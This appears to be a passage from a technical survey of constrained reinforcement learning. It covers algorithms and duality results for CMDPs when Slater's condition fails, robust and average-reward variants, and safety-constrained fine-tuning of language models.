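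Other algorithms bound the strong violation without a known safe policy, but they don't make it zero. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) cites a result by Ghosh and co-authors, whose primal-dual method achieves regret and strong violation of order √T over T episodes in finite CMDPs. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) studies a stricter constraint, under which low costs at one step cannot offset an excess at another. Its analysis assumes only that a safe policy exists from the initial state. The learner may violate the constraint while exploring, but the total excess is bounded.

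## Learning when no policy is strictly feasible

Some constraints rule out strictly feasible policies by design. A hospital may set its staffing budget at the lowest expected cost of treating every patient, so that b = min V_c. The feasible policies are then those with the lowest expected cost, and the reward only determines which of them is optimal. Equality constraints, such as equal expected waiting times for two groups of patients, also rule out strict feasibility. The constraint V_c = b is equivalent to the two inequalities V_c ≤ b and −V_c ≤ −b, whose slacks add up to zero for every policy, so no policy can satisfy both strictly.

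In both cases ξ = 0, and two of the tools from earlier sections fail. The set of optimal multipliers is unbounded, so the usual formula for the cap on λ gives infinity. Tightening the constraints by any κ > 0 leaves no feasible policy. Tightening an equality, for example, would require a cost both below b − κ and above b + κ.

The multiplier problem can be fixed for a single equality constraint V_c = b if some policies have V_c below b and others have V_c above it. In the two-action example with ξ = δ = 0.05, requiring V_c = b leaves only p = 0.5 feasible. The multipliers on V_c ≤ b and V_c ≥ b can grow together without limit, but their difference has to be 10, because otherwise the Lagrangian's optimum is at p = 0 or p = 1. An algorithm can therefore use a single multiplier, which may be negative, and cap its size. This doesn't help achieve zero violation, since an error in either direction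 breaks the equality. The fix also doesn't work for a budget set at the lowest attainable cost.

The linear program still has a solution when no policy is strictly feasible, because it requires only that some policy is feasible. But if a learner overestimates the hospital's costs even slightly, the estimated program has no solution. Optimistic confidence sets avoid this by loosening the constraint, whereas tightening it would shrink the feasible set.

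### Optimistic linear programs

In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) analysed OptCMDP, an algorithm for finite problems with episodes of H steps. Before each episode, the algorithm computes confidence intervals for all rewards, costs and transition probabilities. It then looks for the best policy, assuming the highest rewards, lowest costs and most helpful transition probabilities that these intervals allow.

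With high probability, the intervals contain the true values throughout the run. Every policy that satisfies the true constraint then also satisfies the optimistic one, because the optimistic costs are no higher and the true transition probabilities are among the permitted ones. The program therefore always has a solution, and the chosen policy is estimated to be at least as good as π*, even if no policy satisfies the constraint with a margin.

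The chosen policy may violate the true constraint, but only by about the width of the intervals for the states and actions it visits. After n visits to a state-action pair, this width is roughly proportional to 1/√n, and the sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is about 2√T. Over T episodes, the strong violation is therefore of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and so is the strong regret.

OptCMDP chooses the policy and the transition probabilities together. To avoid multiplying these two unknowns, it uses one variable z(s, a, s′) per step for the probability of visiting s, taking action a and then moving to s′. The confidence intervals become linear constraints on z, but the program is larger. With 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, it has roughly 16,000 variables, and the algorithm solves it again in every episode.

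A variant, OptCMDP-bonus, uses the estimated transition probabilities and covers their uncertainty with a larger bonus on rewards and costs. This reduces the program to about 800 variables. But the larger bonus can push the estimated total costs far below zero, though true totals are never negative. In an unconstrained problem, a learner can cut such values off at zero, but Efroni and colleagues found no way to do this inside the linear program. As a result, the regret bound contains a much larger term that does not depend on T. With at most five possible next states for each state-action pair, this term is about 1.1 billion, compared with about 98,000 for OptCMDP, leaving out constants and logarithms. An algorithm can lose at most 10 units of reward per episode here, so the larger bound is weaker than this trivial limit for the first 100 million episodes.

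Efroni and colleagues assume Slater's condition only for two variants that need less computation, which replace the linear program with multiplier updates. These variants have only weak guarantees, and their regret bounds grow with the upper bound on λ*. For finite problems with fixed reward and cost distributions, the margin therefore makes computation easier but does not improve the rate in T.

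### WC-OPS: moving inside an optimistic feasible set

*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder problem, in which the rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. The constraint costs may be stochastic, meaning drawn from fixed but unknown distributions, or adversarial, meaning that they may change arbitrarily too. The paper's algorithm, Weighted Constrained Optimistic Policy Search (WC-OPS), can be run without knowing which case applies.

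Each step's cost lies between −1 and 1, and the threshold is 0. (Subtracting b/L from the cost of each step puts an ordinary threshold b into this form, for episodes of L steps.) In each episode, WC-OPS does the following:

1. It plays the policy given by its current occupancy measure.
2. It updates the estimated costs and the confidence set for the transition probabilities.
3. It forms the set of all occupancy measures that are consistent with some plausible transition probabilities and whose estimated cost, minus a bonus for uncertainty, is at most 0.
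4. It moves to the point in this set that best balances low estimated loss of reward against closeness to the current occupancy measure, which it measures by a KL divergence.

These steps use no multiplier, so there is no multiplier to keep bounded. With stochastic constraints, the estimated cost of each state-action pair is its sample average, and the bonus is at least as large as the estimation error. With high probability, a truly feasible occupancy measure therefore has an optimistic cost of at most 0 and stays in the set in every episode. Step 4 is online mirror descent, a standard method for changing rewards. It has low regret against any fixed point that stays in the set in every episode, including the occupancy measure of π*.

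The regret and the strong violation are both of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. A 2025 primal-dual algorithm from the same group had regret and weak violation of order

min{√T/ρ², T^(3/4)},

where ρ is a version of the Slater margin, and no bound on strong violation. For T = 10⁸ and ρ = 0.1, both expressions equal a million, while √T is 10,000. With a smaller margin, the older bound stays at a million.

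OptCMDP already achieved the √T rate without a margin for fixed reward distributions, and WC-OPS extends this rate to changing rewards. However, the constants in the WC-OPS bound are large. For 20 states in total, 4 actions, one constraint and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the bound on strong violation exceeds L per episode, the most that any algorithm could incur, for about the first 31 million episodes.

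The results of the synthetic experiments look better than these constants suggest. With stochastic rewards and constraints, WC-OPS had about the same regret as OptCMDP and less than a primal-dual algorithm. Its constraint violation was much lower than both algorithms' in one test and about the same in another. When the rewards changed arbitrarily, WC-OPS had lower regret than OptCMDP and similar violation. Each experiment used only about ten runs.

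### CRPO: a tolerance in place of a margin

Constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO), introduced by Xu et al. (2020), uses neither multipliers nor linear programs. It was a baseline for BSPG in the section on interior optima. In each iteration, CRPO estimates the current policy's costs and compares each with its limit, b_i + η, where η > 0 is a tolerance. If every estimate is within its limit, CRPO stores the policy as a candidate and takes a gradient step to raise the reward. Otherwise, it takes a step to lower one of the excessive costs. At the end, it returns a randomly chosen candidate.

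The theorem for finite problems does not assume a strictly feasible policy, and it allows any initial policy. After T iterations, both the expected reward shortfall and the expected violation are of order

√(|S||A|) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 √T),

if η has the same order.

The tolerance η makes a margin unnecessary. Since the cost of π* is at most b, the current policy's cost exceeds it by at least η, up to estimation error, whenever CRPO takes a step to lower that cost. As in the analysis of NPG-PD, a step from a policy that is clearly worse than π* reduces the KL divergence from π*. This divergence can fall only by a limited amount, so cost-lowering steps cannot take up the whole run. Xu and colleagues show that, whether or not π* has slack, either the algorithm collects many candidates or the candidates are on average at least as good as π*.

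In the earlier example with ξ = 0, the safe action has cost b and the risky action has cost b + 0.05. With η = 0.01, CRPO raises the probability p of the risky action until p passes 0.2, then lowers it. Apart from estimation error, every candidate policy violates the constraint by at most 0.01. Halving η requires about four times as many iterations.

CRPO does not need a model of the transitions. A second theorem covers policies given by neural networks, but its bound has an additional error term that shrinks only slowly as the network becomes wider. On two simulated control tasks with two constraints each, CRPO kept the costs almost exactly at their limits, while a primal-dual method first overshot or undershot them. These tests do not show how either method behaves at ξ = 0.

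### Computation and model knowledge

The methods pay for the missing margin in different ways:

| Method | What it has to know or store | Work per episode or iteration | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | counts for all transitions | linear program with about \|S\|²\|A\|H variables | all policies played |
| OptCMDP-bonus | counts for all transitions | linear program with about \|S\|\|A\|H variables | all policies played |
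| WC-OPS | counts for all transitions, number of episodes | convex program about as large as OptCMDP's | all policies played |
| CRPO | value estimates for the current policy | value estimation and one gradient step | a random candidate |

The programs become impractical when the state space is large. CRPO avoids them, but most of its computation goes to estimating values. For accuracy ε, it needs about 1/ε² iterations with about 1/ε² updates of the value estimates in each, or about 1/ε⁴ updates in total. For ε = 0.01, that is 100 million updates, ignoring constant factors. CRPO also samples from the states that its current policy visits, so its estimates are good only if the policy keeps visiting all relevant states and actions. OptCMDP and WC-OPS explore deliberately, using bonuses that favor rarely tried actions.

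### Why a slowly growing violation is not zero

These guarantees are compatible with the theorem of Chen and colleagues that no sample size fixed in advance ensures zero violation at ξ = 0. A total violation of order √T averages to order 1/√T per episode, and the unavoidable violation in that theorem falls at the same rate.

An optimistic learner may violate the constraint in every episode. In the example with ξ = 0, suppose for simplicity that the learner's estimates are exact but that it still subtracts a bonus of 1/√t from both actions' costs in episode t. The constraint then appears to allow an excess of 1/√t, and the learner uses all of it because the risky action earns more.

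| Episodes so far | Probability of the risky action | Cost above b in this episode | Strong violation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 180 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 1,980 |

The average violation per episode falls from 0.05 to about 0.002, but the probability of the risky action never reaches 0. In their paper on cancellation-free bounds, Müller and colleagues calculate that a √T bound on strong violation lets at most about √T/ε episodes exceed the threshold by ε or more. For ε = 0.01, this allows 100,000 of the first million episodes (10 per cent) and 1 million of the first 100 million (1 per cent). The bound does not limit the number of smaller violations.

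### Constraints that change arbitrarily

If the constraints are adversarial, no algorithm can always keep both regret and violation growing more slowly than the number of episodes, even with a single state. Stradi and colleagues cite this result from *Online learning with sample path constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009). The regret here is relative to the best fixed policy that satisfies the constraint on average over the whole run.

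An example with 1,000 episodes and threshold 0 shows the conflict. The safe action always has reward 0 and cost 0. The risky action always has reward 1, and it costs 1 in each of the first 500 episodes. After that, one of two things happens:

- The risky action costs −1 in each remaining episode. Always taking it then has an average cost of 0, so in hindsight this policy is feasible, with a total reward of 1,000.
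- The risky action still costs 1. Only the safe action is then feasible.

Suppose the learner takes the risky action x times in the first half. If the action's cost then drops, the learner's total reward is at most x + 500, so its regret is at least 500 − x. If the cost stays at 1, nothing can offset the earlier costs, so the violation is at least x. The learner must choose x before it knows which case it is in. Since the two lower bounds add up to 500, either its regret in the first case or its violation in the second is at least 250, a quarter of the number of episodes.

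The conflict remains even with a margin. If the safe action costs −0.1, safe episodes can offset some risky ones. But if the risky action's cost stays at 1, taking it more than 90 times makes the run's total cost positive. A learner that stays within this limit has a regret of at least 410 if that cost drops instead.

### Why the margin returns as a fraction

No learner can match the best fixed policy, so Stradi and colleagues compare WC-OPS with a fraction of the best reward. The fraction depends on ρ, a stricter version of the Slater margin. Some policy must use only state-action pairs whose cost is at most −ρ in every episode and for every constraint. The Slater margin depends only on a policy's expected total cost, so it can be positive even when ρ is 0.

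Over an episode of L steps, this safe policy costs at most −ρL, and any other policy costs at most L. Consider a mixture that follows the safe policy with probability 1/(1 + ρ) and the other policy with probability ρ/(1 + ρ). Its expected cost is at most

−ρL/(1 + ρ) + ρL/(1 + ρ) = 0,

however the costs change. The estimated costs in WC-OPS are weighted averages of observed costs, so the mixture also satisfies the estimated constraints and always stays in the set from which the algorithm chooses. Rewards are non-negative, so the mixture earns at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of the other policy's reward. That other policy can even be the one that would be best without any constraint.

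WC-OPS therefore earns at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best unconstrained reward, minus a term of order √T. The fraction is 1/2 for ρ = 1 and about 9 per cent for ρ = 0.1. The margin ρ does not appear in the √T term, but when ρ = 0 the fraction is 0 and the bound does not guarantee any reward.

The weak violation remains of order √T even when ρ = 0. WC-OPS achieves this by tracking the total cost it has observed. If the total exceeds a limit of order √T, the algorithm gives recent observations more weight so that its estimates follow the changed costs. With stochastic constraints, the total stays below the limit with high probability, and the estimates remain ordinary averages. The result for ρ = 0 still assumes that some policy incurs no positive cost in any step of any episode.

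### Constraints that change slowly

Ding and Lavaei limit the total change, B, in rewards, costs, transition probabilities and optimal policies over T episodes. Their algorithm takes B, or an upper bound on it, as an input and periodically discards old estimates. They compare its performance in each episode with that of the best policy for that episode's own constraint.

If every episode has a Slater margin of at least ξ, and the learner knows ξ, then regret and weak violation in finite problems are both of order T^(2/3)B^(1/3)/ξ, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem. If every episode is feasible but the learner knows no margin, it needs to know how much the costs and transitions change between consecutive restarts. It can then achieve regret of order T^(2/3) and violation of order T^(5/6), or T^(3/4) for both, or something in between, again multiplied by B^(1/3). Knowing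 the margin gives better powers of T, but dividing by ξ can make the bounds worse. For a million episodes and ξ = 0.1, T^(2/3)/ξ is 100,000, while T^(3/4) is about 32,000.

These results do not contradict the impossibility result, although the costs in the example above change only once. In the example's first 500 episodes, the safe action is the best policy under each episode's own constraint. To match Ding and Lavaei's benchmark, the learner therefore never has to take the risky action in the hope that later episodes will make up for it.

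### Detecting that no policy is feasible

A designer who sets b close to the lowest attainable cost may accidentally set it below that cost, so that no policy is feasible and ξ < 0. Dual descent then raises λ forever. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) gives a method that detects infeasibility when the transition probabilities are known.

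The method keeps two tables: d, which satisfies the flow equations, and z, which satisfies the cost constraints. From an auxiliary table w, each iteration

1. finds the d that best balances high reward against closeness to w,
2. sets z to the point closest to 2d − w among those that satisfy the cost constraints,
3. adds z − d to w.

If the problem is feasible and the constraints are linear, as in an ordinary CMDP, d and z converge to the same optimal occupancy measure even when no policy is strictly feasible. For constraints with curved boundaries, Grontas and colleagues assume a form of strict feasibility.

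If the problem is infeasible, d and z cannot be equal, and the change in w from one iteration to the next converges to the shortest gap between the sets containing d and z. This gap is nonzero exactly when no policy is feasible. With linear constraints, d converges to the best policy for the problem with its constraints shifted by this gap. In the two-action example with ξ = −0.01, the shift raises the threshold by 0.01, and d converges to the safe action. With several constraints, the shortest gap between occupancy measures may not give the smallest constraint violation.

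The change in w can stay near a misleading value for many iterations, so the stopping test uses d. The test reports infeasibility when d has almost stopped changing but still violates a constraint by more than a set tolerance. It cannot detect infeasibility smaller than this tolerance.

In one simulation of the method, an agent had to cross a 25 × 25 grid with 45 obstacles, with limits on both collisions and travel time. When the limits were incompatible, the agent mostly avoided obstacles instead of heading for the destination. With a stricter limit on travel time, it appeared to choose at random between a route that was not safe enough and wandering in an obstacle-free part of the grid. On random problems with 5,000 states, 10 actions and many possible transitions, the method took about 11 seconds, compared with 757 seconds for a commercial linear-programming solver, though its objective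 was about 3 per cent worse.

A learner that has to estimate the transition probabilities can use the optimistic program as a one-sided test. If that program has no solution, the true problem is infeasible with high probability. If it has a solution, the true problem may be feasible, or the learner may need more data to detect that it is infeasible. At ξ = 0, no amount of data lets the learner reliably tell which, because at any sample size some problems with a slightly negative ξ are too close to the true one to distinguish.

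## Where a strictly feasible policy does not close the duality gap

A finite CMDP has no duality gap even when no policy is strictly feasible. In other problems, a gap can remain even though a strictly feasible policy exists. This happens in the two-action example with ξ = δ = 0.05 if only deterministic policies are allowed. The safe action is strictly feasible and the risky action exceeds the threshold, so the best feasible policy is the safe action, with reward 0. The dual function is still the larger of 0.05λ and 1 − 0.05λ, because for every λ some deterministic policy maximises the Lagrangian. Its minimum is 0.5, so the duality gap is 0.5.

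A larger margin widens this gap. In general, the gap equals ξ/(ξ + δ), which is 0.9 if the safe action costs b − 0.45 and the risky action still costs b + 0.05.

The gap remains because, without randomisation, the set of achievable costs and rewards is not convex. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its expected cost and expected reward. Randomising between the two actions gives the line segment joining their points, but without randomisation only the endpoints remain. For a fixed λ the Lagrangian is linear in reward and cost, so it has the same maximum over a set of points as over all their weighted averages. The dual value is therefore the best reward that mixtures of the allowed policies could earn within the threshold, even if the problem forbids mixtures, and the gap is the reward lost by forbidding them.

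Slater's condition still bounds the optimal multiplier λ*. The earlier proof holds with the dual value D in place of the best reward, so λ* ≤ (D − V_r(π̄))/ξ, which is 0.5/0.05 = 10 here.

### Policies represented by neural networks

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* proves that the gap is zero for discounted problems with continuous states and actions if Slater's condition holds, rewards and costs are bounded, and the learner may use any randomised policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that expected reward and cost are not concave functions of the policy. The gap is still zero because the average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy, which makes the set of attainable expected rewards and costs convex.

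A neural network of fixed size can represent only some policies, and the average may not be among them. Suppose a policy class for the two-action example contains only the probabilities p = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The best feasible reward is then 0.4 and the dual value is 0.5, so the gap is 0.1. With steps of 0.04 instead of 0.2, the gap is 0.02.

The same 2019 paper bounds the loss in terms of an approximation error ε. For every policy, the class must contain one whose action probabilities differ by at most ε in each state, summed over all actions. Small differences in each step can carry the process into different states, but discounting limits the total effect. If all totals are multiplied by 1 − γ, and no reward or cost exceeds B in size, then replacing a policy by its approximation changes its reward and its cost by at most

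κ = Bε/(1 − γ).

Let v(b) be the best reward over all policies, D_θ the dual value for the restricted class, and λ_κ an optimal multiplier for the unrestricted problem with threshold b − κ. For one constraint, the theorem states that

v(b) ≥ D_θ ≥ v(b) − (1 + λ_κ)κ.

For any fixed λ, restricting the class lowers the maximum of the Lagrangian by at most κ + λκ. Subtracting λκ has the same effect as lowering the threshold by κ, so D_θ is at least v(b − κ) − κ. By the shadow-price inequality, v(b − κ) is at least v(b) − λ_κ κ.

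The theorem compares D_θ with the best reward over all policies, whereas the duality gap of the restricted problem compares D_θ with the best reward within the class. Some policy in the class approximates the best policy for the threshold b − κ, with a cost at most κ higher and a reward of at least v(b − κ) − κ. This policy satisfies the original constraint, so the duality gap within the class is also at most (1 + λ_κ)κ.

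Here the margin must also exceed the effect of the approximation error. If κ < ξ, then λ_κ is at most 2B/(ξ − κ). If κ > ξ, the tightened problem has no solution and the bound does not apply.

The paper states the bound for unscaled totals, but the factor ε/(1 − γ) should then be ε/(1 − γ)². For example, suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it leaves a state for good, γ = 0.9, and every policy in the class has at least a 0.005 probability of leaving at each step. Then ε = 0.01, and the agent earns at most about 9.57 instead of 10. The loss of 0.43 exceeds the stated bound of 0.1, even though every policy satisfies the constraint and the multiplier is zero.

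In the paper's simulation, an agent had to cross a grid by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99 per cent probability. The duality gap vanished when a shortest-path algorithm maximised the Lagrangian exactly. With a coarser policy class, in which groups of neighbouring cells had to share the same action probabilities, the gap grew with the size of the groups, and the agent could not learn a successful policy with the largest groups.

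A large network doesn't guarantee a small ε. Large networks can approximate any continuous function, but in most applications the network outputs only the mean of an action distribution, and sometimes its variance. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. A policy that adds a little noise to one steering angle cannot choose each side half the time, however large the network is. The paper acknowledges this limitation.

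### Deterministic policies in continuous control

Engineers often want deterministic policies because they are easier to check and to trace after a failure. In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) train a noisy policy and switch off the noise at the end. The noise perturbs either each action or, once per episode, the policy's parameters.

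Their analysis assumes that the Lagrangian has a saddle point, a pair (π*, λ*) such that

L(π, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ)

for every allowed policy π and every λ ≥ 0. This implies strong duality. The usual alternative is to assume Slater's condition and a class that covers all Markovian policies, but a deterministic class does not. Montenegro and colleagues assume one saddle point for the noisy problem and another for the deterministic problem, because neither guarantees the other.

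The assumption excludes the deterministic two-action example, because that problem has a duality gap.

With continuous actions, the assumption is sometimes reasonable. Suppose a vehicle chooses a speed a between 0 and 1, with cost a and threshold 0.5. If the reward is 2a − a², each increase in speed adds less reward than the last. The best feasible speed is 0.5, which gives a reward of 0.75 and forms a saddle point with λ* = 1. If the reward is a² instead, the best feasible speed is still 0.5, but its reward is only 0.25. Choosing between speeds 0 and 1 with equal probability would give an expected reward of 0.5, so the deterministic problem has a duality gap of 0.25. Slater's condition holds with margin ξ = 0.5 in both cases.

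Switching off noise of standard deviation σ changes the Lagrangian by at most

(1 + sum of the multipliers) × Kσ√d,

where K measures how sensitive the expected totals are to the perturbation. For noise in the actions, d is the number of action dimensions and K grows with the length of the episode. For noise in the parameters, d is the number of parameters, which can be much larger.

The algorithm doesn't need to know ξ. Like the regularised methods in the section on primal-dual algorithms, it limits the multiplier's size by adding a quadratic penalty on the multiplier, with weight ω, to the Lagrangian. For an optimisation error ε, the expected violation of each constraint is at most 4ε + ωλ*, where λ* is the length of the optimal multiplier vector. A small margin can still matter because it can make λ* large, which requires a smaller ω. With ω proportional to ε, the last noisy policy reaches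 this accuracy after about 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε⁶ samples, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent depends on how quickly the gradient grows away from the optimum. If the policy class is too limited, a constant error remains.

### Long-run averages

Stationary policies can also form a non-convex set when the objective is a long-run average. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, study problems where some stationary policy keeps returning to every state except those that every policy eventually leaves for good. They prove that feasibility alone ensures a zero duality gap and a finite optimal multiplier when there are finitely many states and actions and one constraint.

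Their proof compares the occupancy measures of stationary policies with the polytope defined by the flow equations. These policies produce every interior point and every corner of the polytope, but may miss other points on its boundary. The interior points are enough to approach the best constrained reward over the polytope, unless the constraint leaves only a face, in which case a corner of that face is optimal. The corners are enough to maximise the Lagrangian for each λ. By linear programming duality, the best constrained reward over the polytope equals the minimum over λ of the maximised Lagrangian.

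A zero gap does not mean that an optimal stationary policy exists. In one example, the agent starts in state 1 and can stay in its current state or move to the other. Staying in state 2 earns 1 per step, but the agent must spend at least half its time staying in state 1. A policy that never moves satisfies this requirement with a margin of 1/2. A policy that leaves state 1 with probability 0.01 and state 2 with probability 0.0102 almost exactly meets the requirement and earns about 0.49. Moving less often brings the reward closer to the dual value of 0.5, but no feasible stationary policy reaches it because moving takes time.

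Slater's condition matters again when there are several constraints. Add a cost of 1 for every move to this example, with threshold 0. A stationary policy that keeps moving back and forth violates this new constraint, and one that moves to state 2 and stays there violates the original one. The only feasible stationary policy is to stay in state 1, which gives reward 0. The dual value is still 0.5, because an agent that tossed a coin at the start and then settled in one of the two states would earn an expected reward of 0.5. The gap is therefore 0.5, and no policy is strictly feasible. If a strictly feasible policy existed, mixing its occupancy measure with a little of an interior point would give a strictly feasible interior point, and the first half of the proof would work for any number of constraints.

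Yu and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to problems in which the process can settle in different sets of states. Kallenberg's three-state example from the first section shows that it does not, at least for stationary policies. These policies can make the fraction of time in state 2 equal to 1 or any value from 3/16 to 7/16, but nothing between 7/16 and 1. This fraction is both the reward and the cost, and the cost can be at most 1/2. A stationary policy can therefore satisfy the constraint with a margin of 5/16, and the best feasible reward is 7/16. At λ = 1 the Lagrangian equals 1/2 for every policy, and no other λ gives a lower dual value. The duality gap is therefore 1/16, the same amount that Kallenberg's time-varying policy gains.

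Yu and colleagues' learning algorithm uses Slater's condition, although their duality theorem does not. The algorithm needs a known margin ξ, which gives λ* ≤ 1/ξ, and it clips the multiplier at 2/ξ, as NPG-PD does. The margin also sets the clipping range for its value estimates. For problems with linear features, regret and weak violation over T steps are both of order T^(2/3), compared with T^(3/4) for the best earlier method. For a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000. For small margins, the regret bound grows as 1/ξ, but the leading term of the violation bound does not. The analysis also has to assume that an optimal stationary policy exists, and the two-state example shows that this is a real restriction.

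### Worst-case transition models

A robot's wheels may slip more in use than in training. A robust CMDP allows for this by specifying a set of possible transition models. Each policy is evaluated by its lowest expected reward and its highest expected cost over that set, and the two can occur under different models.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a duality gap even though policies may randomise. The process starts in state 0, which earns 1 per step. One action keeps it there, and the other moves it to state 1 with an uncertain probability between 0.25 and 0.75. From state 1 it always returns to state 0. The constraint sets a minimum expected discounted number of visits to state 1, with discount factor γ = 0.5. The worst-case probability of moving is 0.75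 for the reward but 0.25 for the constraint.

Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22 for a requirement of 1 visit, which no policy can meet because the most that any policy guarantees is 2/9. But their example also has a gap for smaller requirements. With a requirement of 0.1, the margin is about 0.12, and the values are as follows.

| Policy in state 0 | Worst-case reward | Worst-case visits to state 1 |
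|---|---|---|
| always stay | 2 | 0 |
| try to move with probability 0.42 at each step | 1.727 | 0.1 |
| always try to move | 1.455 | 0.222 |
| mixture: always stay (55%) or always try to move (45%) | 1.755 | 0.1 |

The second row is the best feasible stationary policy. The dual value is 1.755, so the gap is about 0.027.

The last row shows where the gap comes from. In an ordinary CMDP, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure as the mixture, and therefore the same reward and cost. That policy depends on the transition probabilities, so in a robust problem a single stationary policy would have to match the mixture under every possible model, and usually none does.

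If the decision-maker may use mixtures of policies, Slater's condition closes the duality gap again. Under any single model, a mixture's reward is the weighted average of its members' rewards, so its worst-case reward is at least the weighted average of their worst-case rewards. Likewise, its worst-case cost is at most the weighted average of their worst-case costs, so the problem is convex in the mixture's weights. Ma and colleagues mention a 2024 proof of strong duality by Zhang and co-authors that also relies on a different policy space.

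Other methods keep stationary policies and avoid multipliers. Kitamura and co-authors (2025) use the epigraph form of the problem, which turns the reward into another constraint. For a target reward t, one looks for the policy that minimises the larger of

t − V_r(π) and V_c(π) − b,

where both values are worst cases. If the minimum is at most zero, some feasible policy earns at least t, and otherwise none does. A binary search over t then finds the best reward. In the example, a target of 1.75 leaves a shortfall of at least 0.006 in the reward or the visits, so the search would lower the target towards 1.727. According to Ma and colleagues, this approach needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations.

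Ma and colleagues' method, RRPO, adapts CRPO by adding a reward target. When a policy meets the constraints and the current target within a tolerance, RRPO stores it and resets the target to that policy's reward. Otherwise, it takes a step to reduce a constraint violation or, if the constraints hold, to raise the reward back toward the target. RRPO needs only about 1/ε² iterations, but its guarantee allows an additional error in both the reward and the constraint violation, proportional to the size of the model set. More computation does not remove this error. An earlier version of the paper omitted the error term, and the authors corrected the proof after a reviewer discussion exposed the mistake.

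This weakens the theoretical case for RRPO because, as the authors concede, an algorithm that ignores model uncertainty has an error of the same order. The experiments support RRPO better than the theory does. Both RRPO and CRPO were trained on a 4 × 6 grid where the agent did not slip. CRPO learned the shortest path, which can violate the constraint when the agent slips, while RRPO learned a longer path that stayed safe.

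### Fine-tuning language models under a constraint

Yu and colleagues include language models that must avoid unsafe outputs among the applications of CMDPs. Fine-tuning such a model usually keeps it close to a reference model. For a prompt x, let π(y | x) be the probability of response y. A constrained version maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ b,

where r scores helpfulness, c scores harm, π_ref is the reference model and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

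Over all possible output distributions, this problem is convex. The model doesn't influence which prompts it receives, so the expected scores are linear in π, and the KL penalty is convex. Slater's condition requires some distribution with a finite penalty and expected harm below b, and it then ensures a zero gap and a bounded multiplier. For each λ, exactly one distribution maximises the Lagrangian:

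π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp[(r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β].

Substituting it into the Lagrangian gives

d(λ) = λb + β E_x[log Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β)].

One can therefore estimate λ* from the reference model's responses before any fine-tuning, then train once with the reward r − λ*c. Because the maximiser is unique, the scalarization fallacy does not arise, and the exact solution at λ* satisfies the constraint.

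The trained network only approximates this solution. The average of two networks' output distributions is generally not the output of a third network of the same size, so the convexity argument does not apply to the network's parameters. Errors in λ also matter, especially when β is small. Suppose the two actions in the example are responses that the reference model gives with equal probability. The optimum is p = 0.5 with λ* = 10. If λ is estimated as 9, the exact maximiser for β = 0.1 has p = 0.73 and exceeds the threshold by 0.023. For β = 1, it has p = 0.525 and exceeds the threshold by only 0.0025.
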